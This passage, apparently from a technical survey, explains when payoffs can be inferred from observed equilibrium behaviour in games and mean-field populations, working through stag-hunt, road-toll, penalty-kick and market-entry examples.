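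The problem becomes solvable if every action that an expert uses at all has probability at least p. The learner then needs about log(1/δ)/p recordings to find out which actions the experts use, and on the order of

(k + log(1/δ))/ε²

to estimate the set to accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ, leaving out logarithmic factors. No method can do better in the worst case. The number of recordings grows with k although each payoff table has k² entries, because the learner only has to estimate two lists of k probabilities. The method itself is simple: it treats the observed frequencies as the true policies and returns every payoff table for which they are an equilibrium.

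Alternatively, the learner can accept all payoffs under which no player could gain more than α by deviating. Barbara and colleagues show that the probabilities then need no lower limit, but the number of recordings grows as 1/α. With α = 0.01, the expression above becomes 100 times larger.

### What noisy players reveal

In an entropy-regularised equilibrium, every player behaves like the noisy single expert discussed earlier, choosing better actions more often but not always. Let μ be player 1's policy and ν player 2's, and let Q₁(s, a, b) be the value to player 1 when the players take actions a and b and then continue in equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi show that μ(a | s) is proportional to

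exp[ Σ_b ν(b | s) Q₁(s, a, b) / λ ].

Taking logarithms for two actions a and a′ and subtracting gives

λ log μ(a | s) − λ log μ(a′ | s) = Σ_b ν(b | s) [ Q₁(s, a, b) − Q₁(s, a′, b) ].

In a game with a single move, Q₁ is the payoff. Player 1's behaviour therefore reveals the average payoff of each action, up to a constant shared by all actions. But the average depends on how often player 2 takes each action, and the formula does not separate the individual payoffs in that average.

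Suppose both hunters have the real payoffs of the stag hunt, with λ = 1 for player 1 and λ = 2.3 for player 2, who is noisier. In equilibrium, player 1 hunts stag 88% of the time and player 2 75%. The table shows three kinds of hunter who would all behave like player 1. Each pair lists the hunter's payoff when the partner hunts stag, then the payoff when the partner hunts hare.

| Player 1's preference | Payoffs for stag | Payoffs for hare | Hunts stag with this partner | Hunts stag if the partner always hunts hare |
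|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to match the partner | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 88% | 27% |
| Likes stag regardless | 2.25, 2.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 88% | 88% |
| Wants to differ from the partner | 0, 11 | 1, 0 | 88% | nearly 100% |

The hunter who wants to match and the one who likes stag regardless both get an average payoff of 2.25 from stag and 0.25 from hare. The hunter who wants to differ gets 0.5 more from each, which has no effect on behaviour. An observer cannot tell these hunters apart however long they hunt with the same partner, but a partner with different habits would reveal the difference.

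The ambiguity grows with the number of actions. If each player has ten actions, player 1 has 100 payoffs in each state, but player 1's behaviour gives only nine independent action probabilities from which to infer them. Payoffs for the opponent's rare actions are especially uncertain. If player 2 hunts hare 1% of the time, changing player 1's payoff for one action against hare by 1 changes that action's average payoff by only 0.01.

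Estimating small probabilities also takes a lot of data. For noisy experts, Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples includes an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which either player takes any action. If a player has two actions and one is worse by 5λ, the player takes the worse one 0.7% of the time, which makes the factor about 500 million.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, show how the averaging can hurt a learner. In one of their examples, a ranger service chooses its patrols and poachers then respond. They prove that in some games of this type, a learner who has only watched the response to one fixed policy cannot reliably bring its loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data.

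### Does noise make the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi use entropy-regularised equilibria because, they argue, these are unique, so the planner does not have to choose among several. In their experiments on simple games, rewards inferred from noisy players produced no new pure equilibria (ones in which nobody randomises) and correlated more closely with the true rewards than those inferred from exact equilibria did.

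Neither advantage holds in general. Player 2's behaviour in the example also fits payoffs that reward a hunter for choosing differently from the partner. If the learner infers such payoffs for both players, the only pure equilibria of the inferred game are the two outcomes in which the players choose differently, and neither is an equilibrium of the real game.

The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique only if there is enough noise relative to the payoffs. If both hunters have the stag hunt's payoffs and λ = 0.2, they almost always hunt stag in one equilibrium, and each does so less than 1% of the time in another, so the payoffs and λ are not enough to predict what they will do. In a two-player zero-sum game with a single move, however, the entropy-regularised equilibrium is unique for any positive λ.

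### Assumptions that separate the payoffs

The observer can learn more if the two hunters are known to have the same payoffs. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. The two players' behaviour gives

0.75x − 0.25y = 2 for player 1, and

0.88x − 0.12y = 2.52 for player 2.

The solution is x = 3 and y = 1, as in the real game. Finding a unique solution depends on the players behaving differently. If both hunted stag equally often and had the same λ, the two equations would be identical. Freihaut and Ramponi work through a similar example.

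The observer can instead assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, f(s, a) for the player's own action and g(s, b) for the opponent's. In a game with a single move, g adds the same average amount to the reward for each of player 1's actions, so player 1's behaviour determines f up to a constant. But this assumption rules out the possibility that the partner's choice affects which animal is better to hunt, which is what makes the stag hunt strategic. The observer would therefore conclude that the hunter prefers stag regardless of what the partner does. In longer games, players can still influence each other through the transitions, but the observer also needs a second environment to remove the freedom in V, as with a single expert.

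In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so both players' behaviour depends on the same payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact and assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If the players have m and n actions, the log probabilities of those actions give m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. The observed equilibrium determines the weights if and only if d of these equations are linearly independent.

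For example, in a penalty kick, a kicker shoots left or right and a goalkeeper dives left or right. The kicker earns θ₁ if the goalkeeper dives the wrong way, plus θ₂ for shooting left, the kicker's better side. The goalkeeper's reward is the negative of the kicker's. With θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = 1 and λ = 1 for both players, the kicker shoots left 62.5% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 62.2% of the time.

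An observer who knows the features and λ can recover the weights. Diving left instead of right costs the kicker θ₁ when the shot goes left and gives the kicker θ₁ when it goes right. The goalkeeper's behaviour therefore gives

(0.625 − 0.375)·θ₁ = log(0.622/0.378),

so θ₁ is about 2. The kicker's behaviour gives

(0.378 − 0.622)·θ₁ + θ₂ = log(0.625/0.375),

so θ₂ is about 1.

If the kicker had no better side, θ₂ would be 0 and both players would choose each side half the time, whatever θ₁ was. The goalkeeper's equation would then be 0·θ₁ = 0, so the rank would fall to 1 and observing more penalties would not help determine θ₁.

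Without features, every entry of the payoff table is a separate unknown. With two players and ten actions each, there are 100 unknown payoffs but only 18 equations. In such cases, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit the data.

Their equations also require λ. Doubling λ and all the payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged, so the observer has to fix the scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates λ together with the payoffs, and in most of its experiments the weight vector has length 1.

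### Earlier work on inverse game theory

Inferring payoffs can be easier than computing an equilibrium. In a congestion game, for example, drivers choose routes, and the delay on each road depends on how many drivers use it. One can describe the game by listing a delay for each road and each number of users, rather than a payoff for every combination of routes. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) studies games with compact descriptions like this. Once the observer knows the players' strategies, each equilibrium condition is a linear inequality in the unknown delays. A linear program can find delays that satisfy all the conditions in polynomial time, even though computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. The program can also combine observations from days when different roads were closed.

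This works only if the observer knows the structure of the game, such as who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when the observer must choose the structure from a list of candidates, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which true-or-false variables must be set to satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause becomes a game with three possible structures, one for each way of satisfying it. Payoffs that explain all the games exist only if the structures can be chosen without requiring any variable to be both true and false.

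Waugh and colleagues limit the regret of the predicted behaviour under every possible weighting of the features, so they do not need to choose a reward. They describe each deviation by how it changes the features. Switching to a back road, for instance, might save five minutes on average but add two junctions. For each deviation from the predicted behaviour, they require these changes to be an average of the changes produced by deviations from the observed behaviour. An average cannot exceed the largest of the values averaged, so under any weights the predicted behaviour has no more regret than the observed behaviour. If the observed play is a correlated equilibrium, the prediction is one too, although the method never finds the true weights.

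This approach can work with little data. In their original experiments, Waugh and colleagues reported exceptionally good performance after observing 0.1% of the game. They also extended the method to new games, where they required the predicted regret to be at most a fixed multiple of the observed regret under every weighting.

The extended requirement can be impossible to meet. Suppose that all the recorded roads are free and the new game has a toll road. If drivers care only about tolls, no deviation from the recorded play would change their reward, so the observed regret is zero. The predicted behaviour would then need zero regret both for drivers who hate tolls and for drivers who love them. In such cases, Waugh and colleagues relax the constraints, which also weakens the guarantee.

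### Can inferred rewards repair a copy?

A learner that knew the rewards would not have the off-path problem in the three-state game from the discussion of copying. In state 3, it would choose top, the safe action for player 1, without having seen anyone play there.

The only evidence the recordings give about state 3 is that player 2 chooses to avoid it. If the learner knows that the game is zero-sum, it can conclude that player 1 can secure at least 0 there. But this is true of both the real payoffs and the table with the two rows swapped, so the learner still does not know whether top or bottom is safe.

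Inferring a reward from fixed recordings and then solving the game cannot guarantee a smaller Nash gap than the lower bounds on copying allow, either in the three-state game or in the harder examples of Freihaut and colleagues. This is because those bounds apply to every method that turns fixed recordings into policies. This general conclusion does not appear in any of the papers above on inferring rewards.

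Noisy experts would sometimes enter state 3 and show which action is safe. But a clone could learn from those visits too, so noise alone gives the reward learner no advantage over the clone.

Features shared between recorded and unrecorded states can give it one. Suppose that a driver takes roads A and B equally often. When empty, A takes 10 minutes and B takes 12. The driver meets three other cars on A and one on B, on average. If every other car adds c minutes, the two roads are equally good when

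10 + 3c = 12 + c,

so c = 1. The learner can now predict that road C, which takes 8 minutes when empty, will take 13 minutes with five other cars on it, although nobody in the recordings has used it. If C is a narrow bridge where each car adds a different delay, the recordings do not determine that delay.

The learner must therefore be able to infer, from the recorded choices, the weight of every feature that matters outside the recorded states. It cannot do this in the three-state game, because nobody wins or loses anything in the recorded states. Adding features to describe the payoffs in state 3 would not help unless the learner already knew those features' weights or could learn them from another source.

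Features can also help a clone, as Viano and colleagues showed, but only if the experts' actions follow the same pattern in recorded and unrecorded states. A reward learner instead needs the same features to have the same value in both. On the road network, a driver might choose A when it is quiet and B when A is busy, while the delay each extra car adds stays the same. The reward learner can use that delay to work out the best route in traffic that the recordings do not contain, if it can also predict what the other drivers will do.

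## Inferring rewards that depend on the population

In the last example, the learner already knew how long each road takes when empty, so it only had to work out the delay per car. An observer of a large population may have to infer both how good each option is in itself and how much crowding reduces its value. A single equilibrium gives only one equation for these two unknowns, and observing it for longer does not add another.

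### Two roads and a toll

Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two roads. If a share x of them takes road 1, each driver on road 1 receives b₁ − c·x and each driver on road 2 receives b₂ − c·(1 − x). Here b₁ and b₂ are the rewards of the empty roads, and c > 0 is the rate at which a road's reward falls as its share of drivers grows.

An observer sees 60% of the drivers on road 1 every day. If this is an equilibrium, the two roads must pay the same, because otherwise some drivers would gain by switching. So b₁ − 0.6c = b₂ − 0.4c, or

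b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c.

This equation holds both for drivers who barely mind crowds and see little difference between the roads, and for drivers who hate crowds and strongly prefer road 1. Someone who only wants to copy the drivers does not need to know which kind they are, since the 60/40 split is an equilibrium in both cases.

Now the city charges a toll of 0.1 on road 1. In the new equilibrium b₁ − 0.1 − cx = b₂ − c(1 − x), and substituting 0.2c for b₁ − b₂ gives

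x = 0.6 − 0.05/c.

If c = 0.5, the share on road 1 falls to 50%. If c = 5, it falls only to 59%, because road 1 improves enough after a few drivers leave that the others have no reason to follow. If c is below 1/12, everyone leaves road 1. A city that wants an even split must charge 0.2c, which is 0.1 when c = 0.5 and 1 when c = 5.

Suppose a navigation app has to assign drivers to roads after the toll comes in. It can keep the old split, or choose a value of c that fits the old data and compute the new equilibrium. The table gives the Nash gap of each plan.

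| Plan | Share on road 1 | Nash gap if c is really 0.5 | Nash gap if c is really 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the old split | 60% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Assume c = 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.45 |
| Assume c = 5 | 59% | 0.053 | 0 |

Planning with a reward that fits the data perfectly can work out worse than copying the drivers. The copy has the same gap in both columns, because 60% of the drivers pay a toll of 0.1 that they could avoid. Assuming c = 0.5 when it is really 5 produces a much larger gap, because the app then sends too many drivers to road 2, where each of them could gain 0.9 by switching back.

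The ranger example from Bergerault and colleagues has the same structure with two players, because the poachers' response to one patrol policy may not show how they would respond to another. In the road example, the toll changes the traffic that each driver responds to.

### Terms that vanish at the observed population

The difficulty is not specific to roads. Let ρᴱₙ be the experts' population distribution at time step n. A reward r fits the demonstrations if the experts' policy πᴱ maximises V(π, ρᴱ) with the population held fixed. This value depends on the numbers r(s, a, ρᴱₙ) and on no other values of r. Now take any function g for which

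g(s, a, ρᴱₙ) = 0 for every state s, action a and time step n.

Every policy earns the same under r + g as under r when played against the experts' population. So r + g fits the demonstrations if and only if r does, and no amount of data from this equilibrium can distinguish the two rewards.

Requiring the reward to change smoothly with the population does not solve the problem. For any function k(s, a), the term

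g(s, a, ρ) = k(s, a) · minₙ ‖ρ − ρᴱₙ‖₁

is zero along the observed path and changes gradually away from it. A population that passes through several distributions shows the reward at each of them, but the reward can still take any value elsewhere unless the observer restricts its form.

Let u be the reward on both roads at the observed split, x = 0.6. The rewards are then u − c(x − 0.6) on road 1 and u + c(x − 0.6) on road 2. At x = 0.6, both rewards equal u for any value of the crowding coefficient c.

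This ambiguity differs from potential shaping, which leaves all best responses and equilibria unchanged for every population. On the two roads, shaping corresponds to raising b₁ and b₂ by the same amount, which changes no prediction about traffic, even under a toll. An invisible term g has no effect at the observed population, but it can favour some policies over others at other populations, so it can change how drivers respond to a toll.

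The two ambiguities combine when crowding also affects where actions lead. A shaping term contains transition probabilities, which in this case depend on the population ρ. If an observer computes the term from the probabilities at ρᴱ, it cancels along the observed path but may not cancel when the population changes. The computed term is then the sum of a harmless shaping term and a term that is invisible along the observed path.

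Noisy choices do not help either, although they reveal how much better one action is than another. If the drivers play an entropy-regularised equilibrium, the 60/40 split gives

λ log(0.6/0.4) = b₁ − b₂ − 0.2c,

which is still one equation for b₁ − b₂ and c, even if the observer knows λ. With λ = 0.1, the toll would reduce the share on road 1 to 53% if c = 0.5 and to 59% if c = 5.

Methods that describe the reward by known features run into the same problem. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) studies populations whose distribution stays constant. In its simpler version, the reward is a weighted sum of features that may depend on the population. The method looks for the most random policy that keeps the experts' distribution constant and matches their average features, and it evaluates every feature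 at that one distribution.

For the two roads, one feature could mark road 1 and the other could be minus the share of drivers on the chosen road. Their weights are b₁ − b₂ and c. At the observed split, the crowding feature is −0.6 on road 1 and −0.4 on road 2, so raising c by 5 and b₁ − b₂ by 1 changes no prediction. Many pairs of weights therefore fit equally well, and the result depends on how the learner chooses among them. Suppose that λ = 1 and the learner starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient of the likelihood. It ends at b₁ − b₂ = 0.39 and c = −0.08. The fit is perfect, but because c is negative, the drivers appear to enjoy crowds. This ambiguity does no harm for Alkır and colleagues' purpose, which is to recover a policy that explains the observed behaviour.

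*Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) formally defines consistency and identifiability for families of games that differ in a parameter θ. Two values of θ are consistent if they lead to the same probability distribution over observations. The family is identifiable if no two different values are consistent. In the road example, θ is the pair (b₁ − b₂, c), and all pairs with b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c are consistent with each other when the observer sees only the split.

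They prove that consistent parameters share their equilibria if the transition probabilities are known and the same for all θ, and if the observer sees the population's states and actions at every step. If there are common shocks, the observer must also be able to reconstruct them from these observations. This explains why a copier can use any consistent c as long as nothing changes.

They also give a sufficient condition for identifiability. For any two parameters and any population behaviour possible under both, best responses to that behaviour must never produce the same distribution under the two parameters. This requirement is demanding, and it fails even when c is known and the observed split determines b₁ − b₂. For instance, if only 10% of drivers are on road 1, taking road 1 is the best response for many different values of b₁ − b₂. Lambrecht and Laurière leave more general conditions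 to future work.

### New starting points

Changing where a population starts, like adding a toll, can move it away from the observed distribution. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs*, analyse this case for players who control a continuous state, such as a position. Each player's cost has quadratic terms for its position and effort, plus a term that depends on the population's average position.

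In equilibrium, a player's action is the sum of two parts. One is proportional to the player's own position, by a factor that varies over time but is the same for every starting population. The other depends on the path of the population's average, so for a given starting population it is a function of time alone. Someone who knows how actions affect positions can therefore recover both parts for the starting populations they have seen, without knowing the costs, if their observations are varied enough.

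For a new starting population, the average position follows a different path, so the observer needs to know how the players' costs depend on that average. If the average is zero at the start of every recording, then in this model it stays at zero, and so does the cost term that contains it. The recordings therefore look the same however much the players care about the average.

Other ambiguities in the same model are harmless. For example, doubling all the costs doesn't change behaviour from any starting point. In 100 simulated trials with varied starting populations, Lambrecht and Laurière reproduced the observed paths with median errors typically below 1%, even though their estimates of the cost of effort were relatively inaccurate.

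### What is the population optimising?

The equation b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c assumes that each driver maximises their own reward. Suppose instead that one company runs all the cars and chooses x to maximise the average reward

W(x) = x(b₁ − cx) + (1 − x)(b₂ − c(1 − x)).

If the company chooses x = 0.6, the derivative of W must be zero there, which gives

b₁ − b₂ = 0.4c.

The company counts the delay that each car causes for the others, so it sends 60% of its cars to road 1 only if road 1 is much better. If the drivers are selfish, assuming that a company controls them gives an estimate twice the true difference between the roads. Using that estimate to predict selfish behaviour would put 70% of drivers on road 1, although the observed share is 60%. The company would also respond less to the toll. With c = 0.5, the share on road 1 would fall to 55% under the company and to 50% with selfish drivers.

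Yang and colleagues made the company's assumption in 2018, in the early work that treated the observed population as socially optimal. They turned the mean-field game into a decision problem for a single agent. The agent's state is the population distribution ρ, its action is the policy π that everyone follows at that step, and its reward is the population's average,

r̄(ρ, π) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a, ρ).

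Ordinary IRL can then infer r̄. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this population-level inference in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*. They show that the best policy in the single-agent problem is the social optimum, so reducing the game to that problem is right only for a fully cooperative population.

They proposed individual-level inference instead. It looks for a reward r(s, a, ρ) under which the experts' policy is a best response to the experts' population. The two approaches test a candidate reward as follows:

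| Approach | A reward fits if | Result for a 60/40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Population level | V(πᴱ, ρ(πᴱ)) = max over π of V(π, ρ(π)) | b₁ − b₂ = 0.4c |
| Individual level | V(πᴱ, ρᴱ) = max over π of V(π, ρᴱ) | b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c |

The population and individual levels differ only in whether the population changes along with the policy. Trying a different policy moves all the drivers at the population level, but only one driver at the individual level, where the split stays at 60/40.

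Even a perfect estimate of the average reward would not show what each driver wants. Suppose the city charges each driver on road 2 an amount kx and pays each driver on road 1 an amount k(1 − x). The payments and charges cancel, so the average reward doesn't change at any split. But for each driver, the advantage of road 1 over road 2 grows by k, so the equilibrium share on road 1 rises by k/(2c).

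Chen and colleagues say their method also suits cooperative populations, because they regard a social optimum as a special kind of equilibrium. But a social optimum is generally not an equilibrium. On these roads, if b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c, the social optimum puts 55% of drivers on road 1. The reward on road 1 is then 0.1c higher than on road 2, so a selfish driver on road 2 would switch. For the company's fleet, individual-level inference therefore gives the wrong answer, 0.2c instead of 0.4c. The observer has to know from some other source whether the cars belong to one company.

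Individual-level inference does not find c either. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward parameters are among the solutions of their equation, but in the two-road example every value of c is part of some solution. Chen and colleagues do not try to find all the solutions, since any of them explains the demonstrations. However, the toll example shows that these solutions can make very different predictions.

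### Partly altruistic drivers

Real drivers may fall between these extremes. Suppose that each driver gives weight κ to the delay they cause for others, where κ = 0 is selfish and κ = 1 is fully altruistic. They then act as if the cost of crowding were (1 + κ)c. The observed split implies b₁ − b₂ = 0.2(1 + κ)c, and after the toll

x = 0.6 − 0.05/[(1 + κ)c].

Selfish drivers with c = 1 and fully altruistic drivers with c = 0.5 therefore respond identically to this and any other toll. We can infer the product (1 + κ)c from experiments with tolls, but not κ and c separately. The difference matters to a city deciding whether to charge a toll, because 60/40 is already the best split if the drivers are fully altruistic, whereas moving some of them to road 2 would raise the average reward if they are selfish.

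*Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi, 2026) shows that an observer who knows the cost of the interaction can measure altruism. In the paper's model, players exploit a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each player's effort raises their own wealth but is costly. To protect the resource, a regulator imposes one cost that depends on a player's own wealth and another that depends on the population's average wealth. A selfish player takes the average as given, while a more altruistic player acts as if it moved partly with their own choices.

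In equilibrium, effort is a linear function of wealth. The regulator can compute the players' cost of effort from the slope of this function and then their altruism from its intercept, as long as the population's average wealth is not always zero. If everyone is selfish, the intercept is zero. The method accurately recovered an altruism level of 0.1 in simulations with 100 players.

The calculation works because the regulator sets both of the other costs and so knows them. Altruism and the cost attached to average wealth affect the players' behaviour only through their product, so a regulator who didn't know that cost would face the same problem as the city with its tolls. Cao and colleagues attribute their positive result to the model's strong structure and warn that in more general settings different combinations of preferences and costs may lead to similar behaviour.

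### Why a copier can ignore the population

Some adversarial methods include the population as an input to their intermediate reward. Ramponi and colleagues call this input superfluous for copying, because the learner only sees the experts' distribution. For the same reason, these methods cannot learn how the experts' reward depends on the population. In the two-road example, a neural network that takes x as an input sees x = 0.6 in every training example. Its output at x = 0.5 depends on its architecture and initial weights, not on the drivers. This does not affect the copy, but anyone who used the network to predict the effect of a toll would be relying on an arbitrary value of c.

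Ramponi and colleagues' proposal to let the learner's population drive the simulator does not solve this problem, because the simulator may pass through many splits during training, but the experts' choices are known only at 60/40. They leave recovering the true reward to future work and note that it may require a different approach.

### One commuter who behaves like a population

The same ambiguity can arise with a single agent. Suppose that one commuter takes road 1 on 60% of days and road 2 on the rest. The commuter prefers road 1 but gets bored with any road that they use often, and chooses x to maximise

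F(x) = b₁x + b₂(1 − x) − (c/2)·[x² + (1 − x)²].

At the maximum, b₁ − b₂ = c(2x − 1) = 0.2c. A population of selfish drivers satisfies the same equation, with crowding in place of boredom.

Standard IRL assigns a fixed reward to each road, and an agent who maximises fixed rewards uses both roads only if they are equally good. The observer would therefore conclude that b₁ = b₂ and wrongly rule out the commuter's real preference for road 1.

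The commuter's behaviour is an example of concave-utility reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a concave function F(d) of its occupancy measure d. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective is the sum of the entries of d weighted by their rewards. A concave F can also describe an agent who explores widely, avoids risk or prefers to stay close to old habits.

Geist and colleagues proved in 2022 that every problem of this kind is equivalent to a mean-field game. The reward in that game is the gradient of F,

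R(s, a, d) = ∂F(d)/∂d(s, a).

The reason is the usual condition for the maximum of a concave function. An occupancy measure d* maximises F exactly when moving towards any other achievable d does not increase F to first order:

Σ R(s, a, d*)·[d(s, a) − d*(s, a)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over states and actions. This inequality also says that no policy earns more than d* against a population that behaves according to d*, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

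The equivalence also shows what went wrong when Yang and colleagues treated the population as one agent. The company's objective W has the same form as F, but with c in place of c/2. Selfish drivers on these two roads act like a single agent, but that agent maximises F, not the drivers' average reward. A population can be treated as a single agent in this way only in games whose reward is the gradient of some function, a subclass of mean-field games.

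Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, use the equivalence in the other direction. To infer the reward of an agent with a concave utility, they solve the inverse problem for the corresponding mean-field game. A reward R is feasible if the observed occupancy measure dᴱ is an equilibrium, meaning that

max over d of Σ R(s, a, dᴱ)·d(s, a) = Σ R(s, a, dᴱ)·dᴱ(s, a).

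R is evaluated here only at dᴱ, so terms that vanish there still cannot be inferred. For example, the commuter's 60/40 habit does not show how strong the boredom is. Because F is concave, c cannot be negative, but concavity sets no upper limit on it.

Their motivating example is a ship's captain who can sail to ports worth 10, 5 or 1, past dangerous waters worth −100. The captain knows they make mistakes and heads for the second-best port, because the route there leaves more room for error. Standard IRL rejects the true rewards, since under them a captain who made no mistakes would sail to the best port. Çelikok and colleagues' larger feasible set is meant to include the true reward in such cases. But a reward in this set can depend on infinitely many possible occupancy measures, even with finitely many states and actions, so in practice the observer must assume a particular form for the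 reward.

Limited data add more error. Çelikok and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate of the agent's policy does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the feasible set. In the two-road example, b₁ − b₂ = c(2x − 1), so the effect of an error in x grows with c. If c = 5, misjudging the split by one percentage point changes the inferred difference between the roads by 0.1, as much as the toll.

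## What further observations identify the reward

On the two roads, one toll is enough to find the crowding coefficient c. Before the toll, the 60/40 split gives b₁ − b₂ = 0.2c. Suppose the city charges 0.1 on road 1 and the drivers settle at 50/50. Both roads are then equally crowded, so the toll must cancel the advantage that road 1 has when empty, which gives b₁ − b₂ = 0.1. The two equations give c = 0.5, and the city can then predict the split under any other toll.

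If the share on road 1 after the toll is x, the estimate is

c = 0.05/(0.6 − x).

The estimate of c is most accurate when drivers react strongly to the toll. If c is 0.5, misjudging x by half a percentage point changes the estimate by about 5%. If c is 5, x falls only to 59%, and the same mistake can put the estimate anywhere from 3.3 to 10. With a toll of 1, the error would again be about 5%.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that crowding costs grow in proportion to the share of drivers. Suppose instead that they can follow any curve, and let g(x) be the extra cost of crowding on road 1 compared with road 2. A toll τ then gives b₁ − b₂ − τ = g(x), so each toll adds only one point on the curve.

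Not every new observation helps. Suppose half as many people drive on Sundays. The two roads are equally good when the traffic on road 1 exceeds the traffic on road 2 by (b₁ − b₂)/c, which we already know from the weekday split is 0.2. So on Sundays 35% of the usual total takes road 1 and 15% takes road 2 whatever c is, and observing this traffic gives no new information about c.

### A second partner

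In the stag hunt with noisy players, three kinds of hunter all chose stag 88% of the time, and the data could not distinguish them because their partner's probability of hunting stag was fixed at 75%. Observing them with a partner who hunts stag half the time would distinguish them. The hunter who wants to match the partner would choose stag 73% of the time, the one who likes stag regardless of the partner's choice 88%, and the one who wants to differ from the partner 99%.

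The new partner adds a second equation. Let x be the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare. For the hunter who wants to match, the two partners give 0.75x − 0.25y = 2 and 0.5x − 0.5y = 1, so x = 3 and y = 1. In a game with a single move, an observer needs as many sufficiently different partner policies as the partner has actions to find these advantages.

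A partner who hunts stag 74% of the time would also give a second equation, just as good in theory. But the hunter who wants to match would then choose stag 87.7% of the time, and the one who likes stag regardless would choose it 88.1% of the time, so telling the two hunters apart would take more than 20,000 hunts. With the partner who hunts stag half the time, a few dozen hunts are enough.

### Changing the rival or changing the transitions

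Longer games have both the averaging ambiguity and the ambiguity from potential shaping. Liu and Lin work out which changes remove each one. They consider a firm that repeatedly decides whether to serve a market where rivals may also be active. Its payoff u(s, a, b) depends on the state s, its own action a and the rivals' actions b. The observer knows the discount factor and how noisy the firm's choices are, and sees the firm under several transition laws or rival policies. The firm's payoffs must stay the same across them.

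Watching more rival policies cannot remove the shaping ambiguity. A shaping term cancels in the firm's decisions for each rival action b separately, so it still cancels when the rivals change how often they take each action. A second transition law generally removes the ambiguity, up to a constant, as with a single expert. A subsidy that changes only a rival's policy does not count as a second law.

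New transition laws, in turn, cannot remove the averaging ambiguity. Suppose that there are two states and one rival, and the firm may or may not receive the following bonus, whatever its own action:

| | Rival out | Rival in |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1 | +1 |
| State 2 | +1 | −1 |

If the rival is in half the time in both states, the bonus averages 0 in both. If the rival is in 75% of the time in state 1 and 25% in state 2, it averages 0.5 in both. Either way, the firm gets the same average bonus wherever it goes, so the bonus gives it no reason to behave differently, even if we change where its actions lead. The bonus does change the firm's behavior under a third policy, where the rival is in 75% of the time in both states. The bonus then averages 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2, so a firm that receives it will try to reach state 1.

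The number of rival policies an observer needs follows from counting equations. With M states and K possible rival actions, a bonus of this kind consists of MK numbers. To stay hidden under one rival policy, it must have the same average in all M states, which is M − 1 equations. After E policies, at least MK − (M − 1)E dimensions remain hidden. One of them is a constant that no behaviour can reveal, so the observer needs at least

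⌈(MK − 1)/(M − 1)⌉

rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. With two states and two rival actions, this is three.

The next table shows how the two kinds of change combine when the firm also has two actions. There are eight payoffs to find, and each entry is the number of dimensions that remain unknown in the best case.

| | Two rival policies | Three rival policies |
|---|---|---|
| One transition law | 4 | 2 |
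| Two transition laws | 2 | 1 |

The unknown part shrinks to the harmless constant only with three policies and two laws. Adding laws to the two-policy column, or policies to the one-law row, never brings the number below 2.

The requirement becomes hard to meet with many rivals. With 12 states and five rivals, each either in or out, there are 32 joint rival actions, so the observer needs 35 different rival policies. Assumptions about the payoff reduce this number, because K then counts only the independent features of the rivals' actions that the payoff can depend on. If each rival's presence adds its own amount to the payoff, K is 6 and seven policies are enough. If the payoff changes in proportion to the number of active rivals, K is 2 and three policies are enough.

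Such assumptions can also make a second transition law unnecessary. A shaping term depends on the rivals' actions through the transition probabilities. If those probabilities depend on all five rivals jointly, most shaping terms do not have the assumed additive form, so the assumption rules them out. But when the firm has two actions, each rival policy observed under a single law gives only one equation per state. With 12 states, the observer then needs at least 12 rival policies instead of seven.

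### When identification carries almost no information

In the counts above, any difference between rival policies is enough, however small. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 under three policies can satisfy them, but an observer would learn almost nothing from such small differences, for the same reason that the 74% hunting partner was of little use.

Liu and Lin show how quickly the information disappears. Let all the observed rival policies lie within a distance η of a common baseline, and let j be the largest number of rivals whose actions interact in the payoff. Then some change of size 1 in the payoffs alters the firm's observable choices by at most

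C·ηʲ,

where the constant C does not depend on how many transition laws or rival policies the observer collects within that range.

The exponent arises because rivals randomise independently. Suppose that two rivals each normally enter half the time, and the firm's payoff includes the interaction term (b₁ − 0.5)(b₂ − 0.5), where b₁ and b₂ are 1 if the corresponding rival enters and 0 if it stays out. If both rivals raise their entry probability by 0.1, the average of this term rises from 0 to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If only one rival changes its probability, the average stays at 0.

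The data needed grows as 1/η²ʲ. If the rivals' policies differ by only a tenth as much, the learner needs about 100 times as much data when each rival affects the payoff separately, and about 10,000 times as much when pairs of rivals interact. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's angle θ₂ measures a similar weakness when transition laws are nearly alike.

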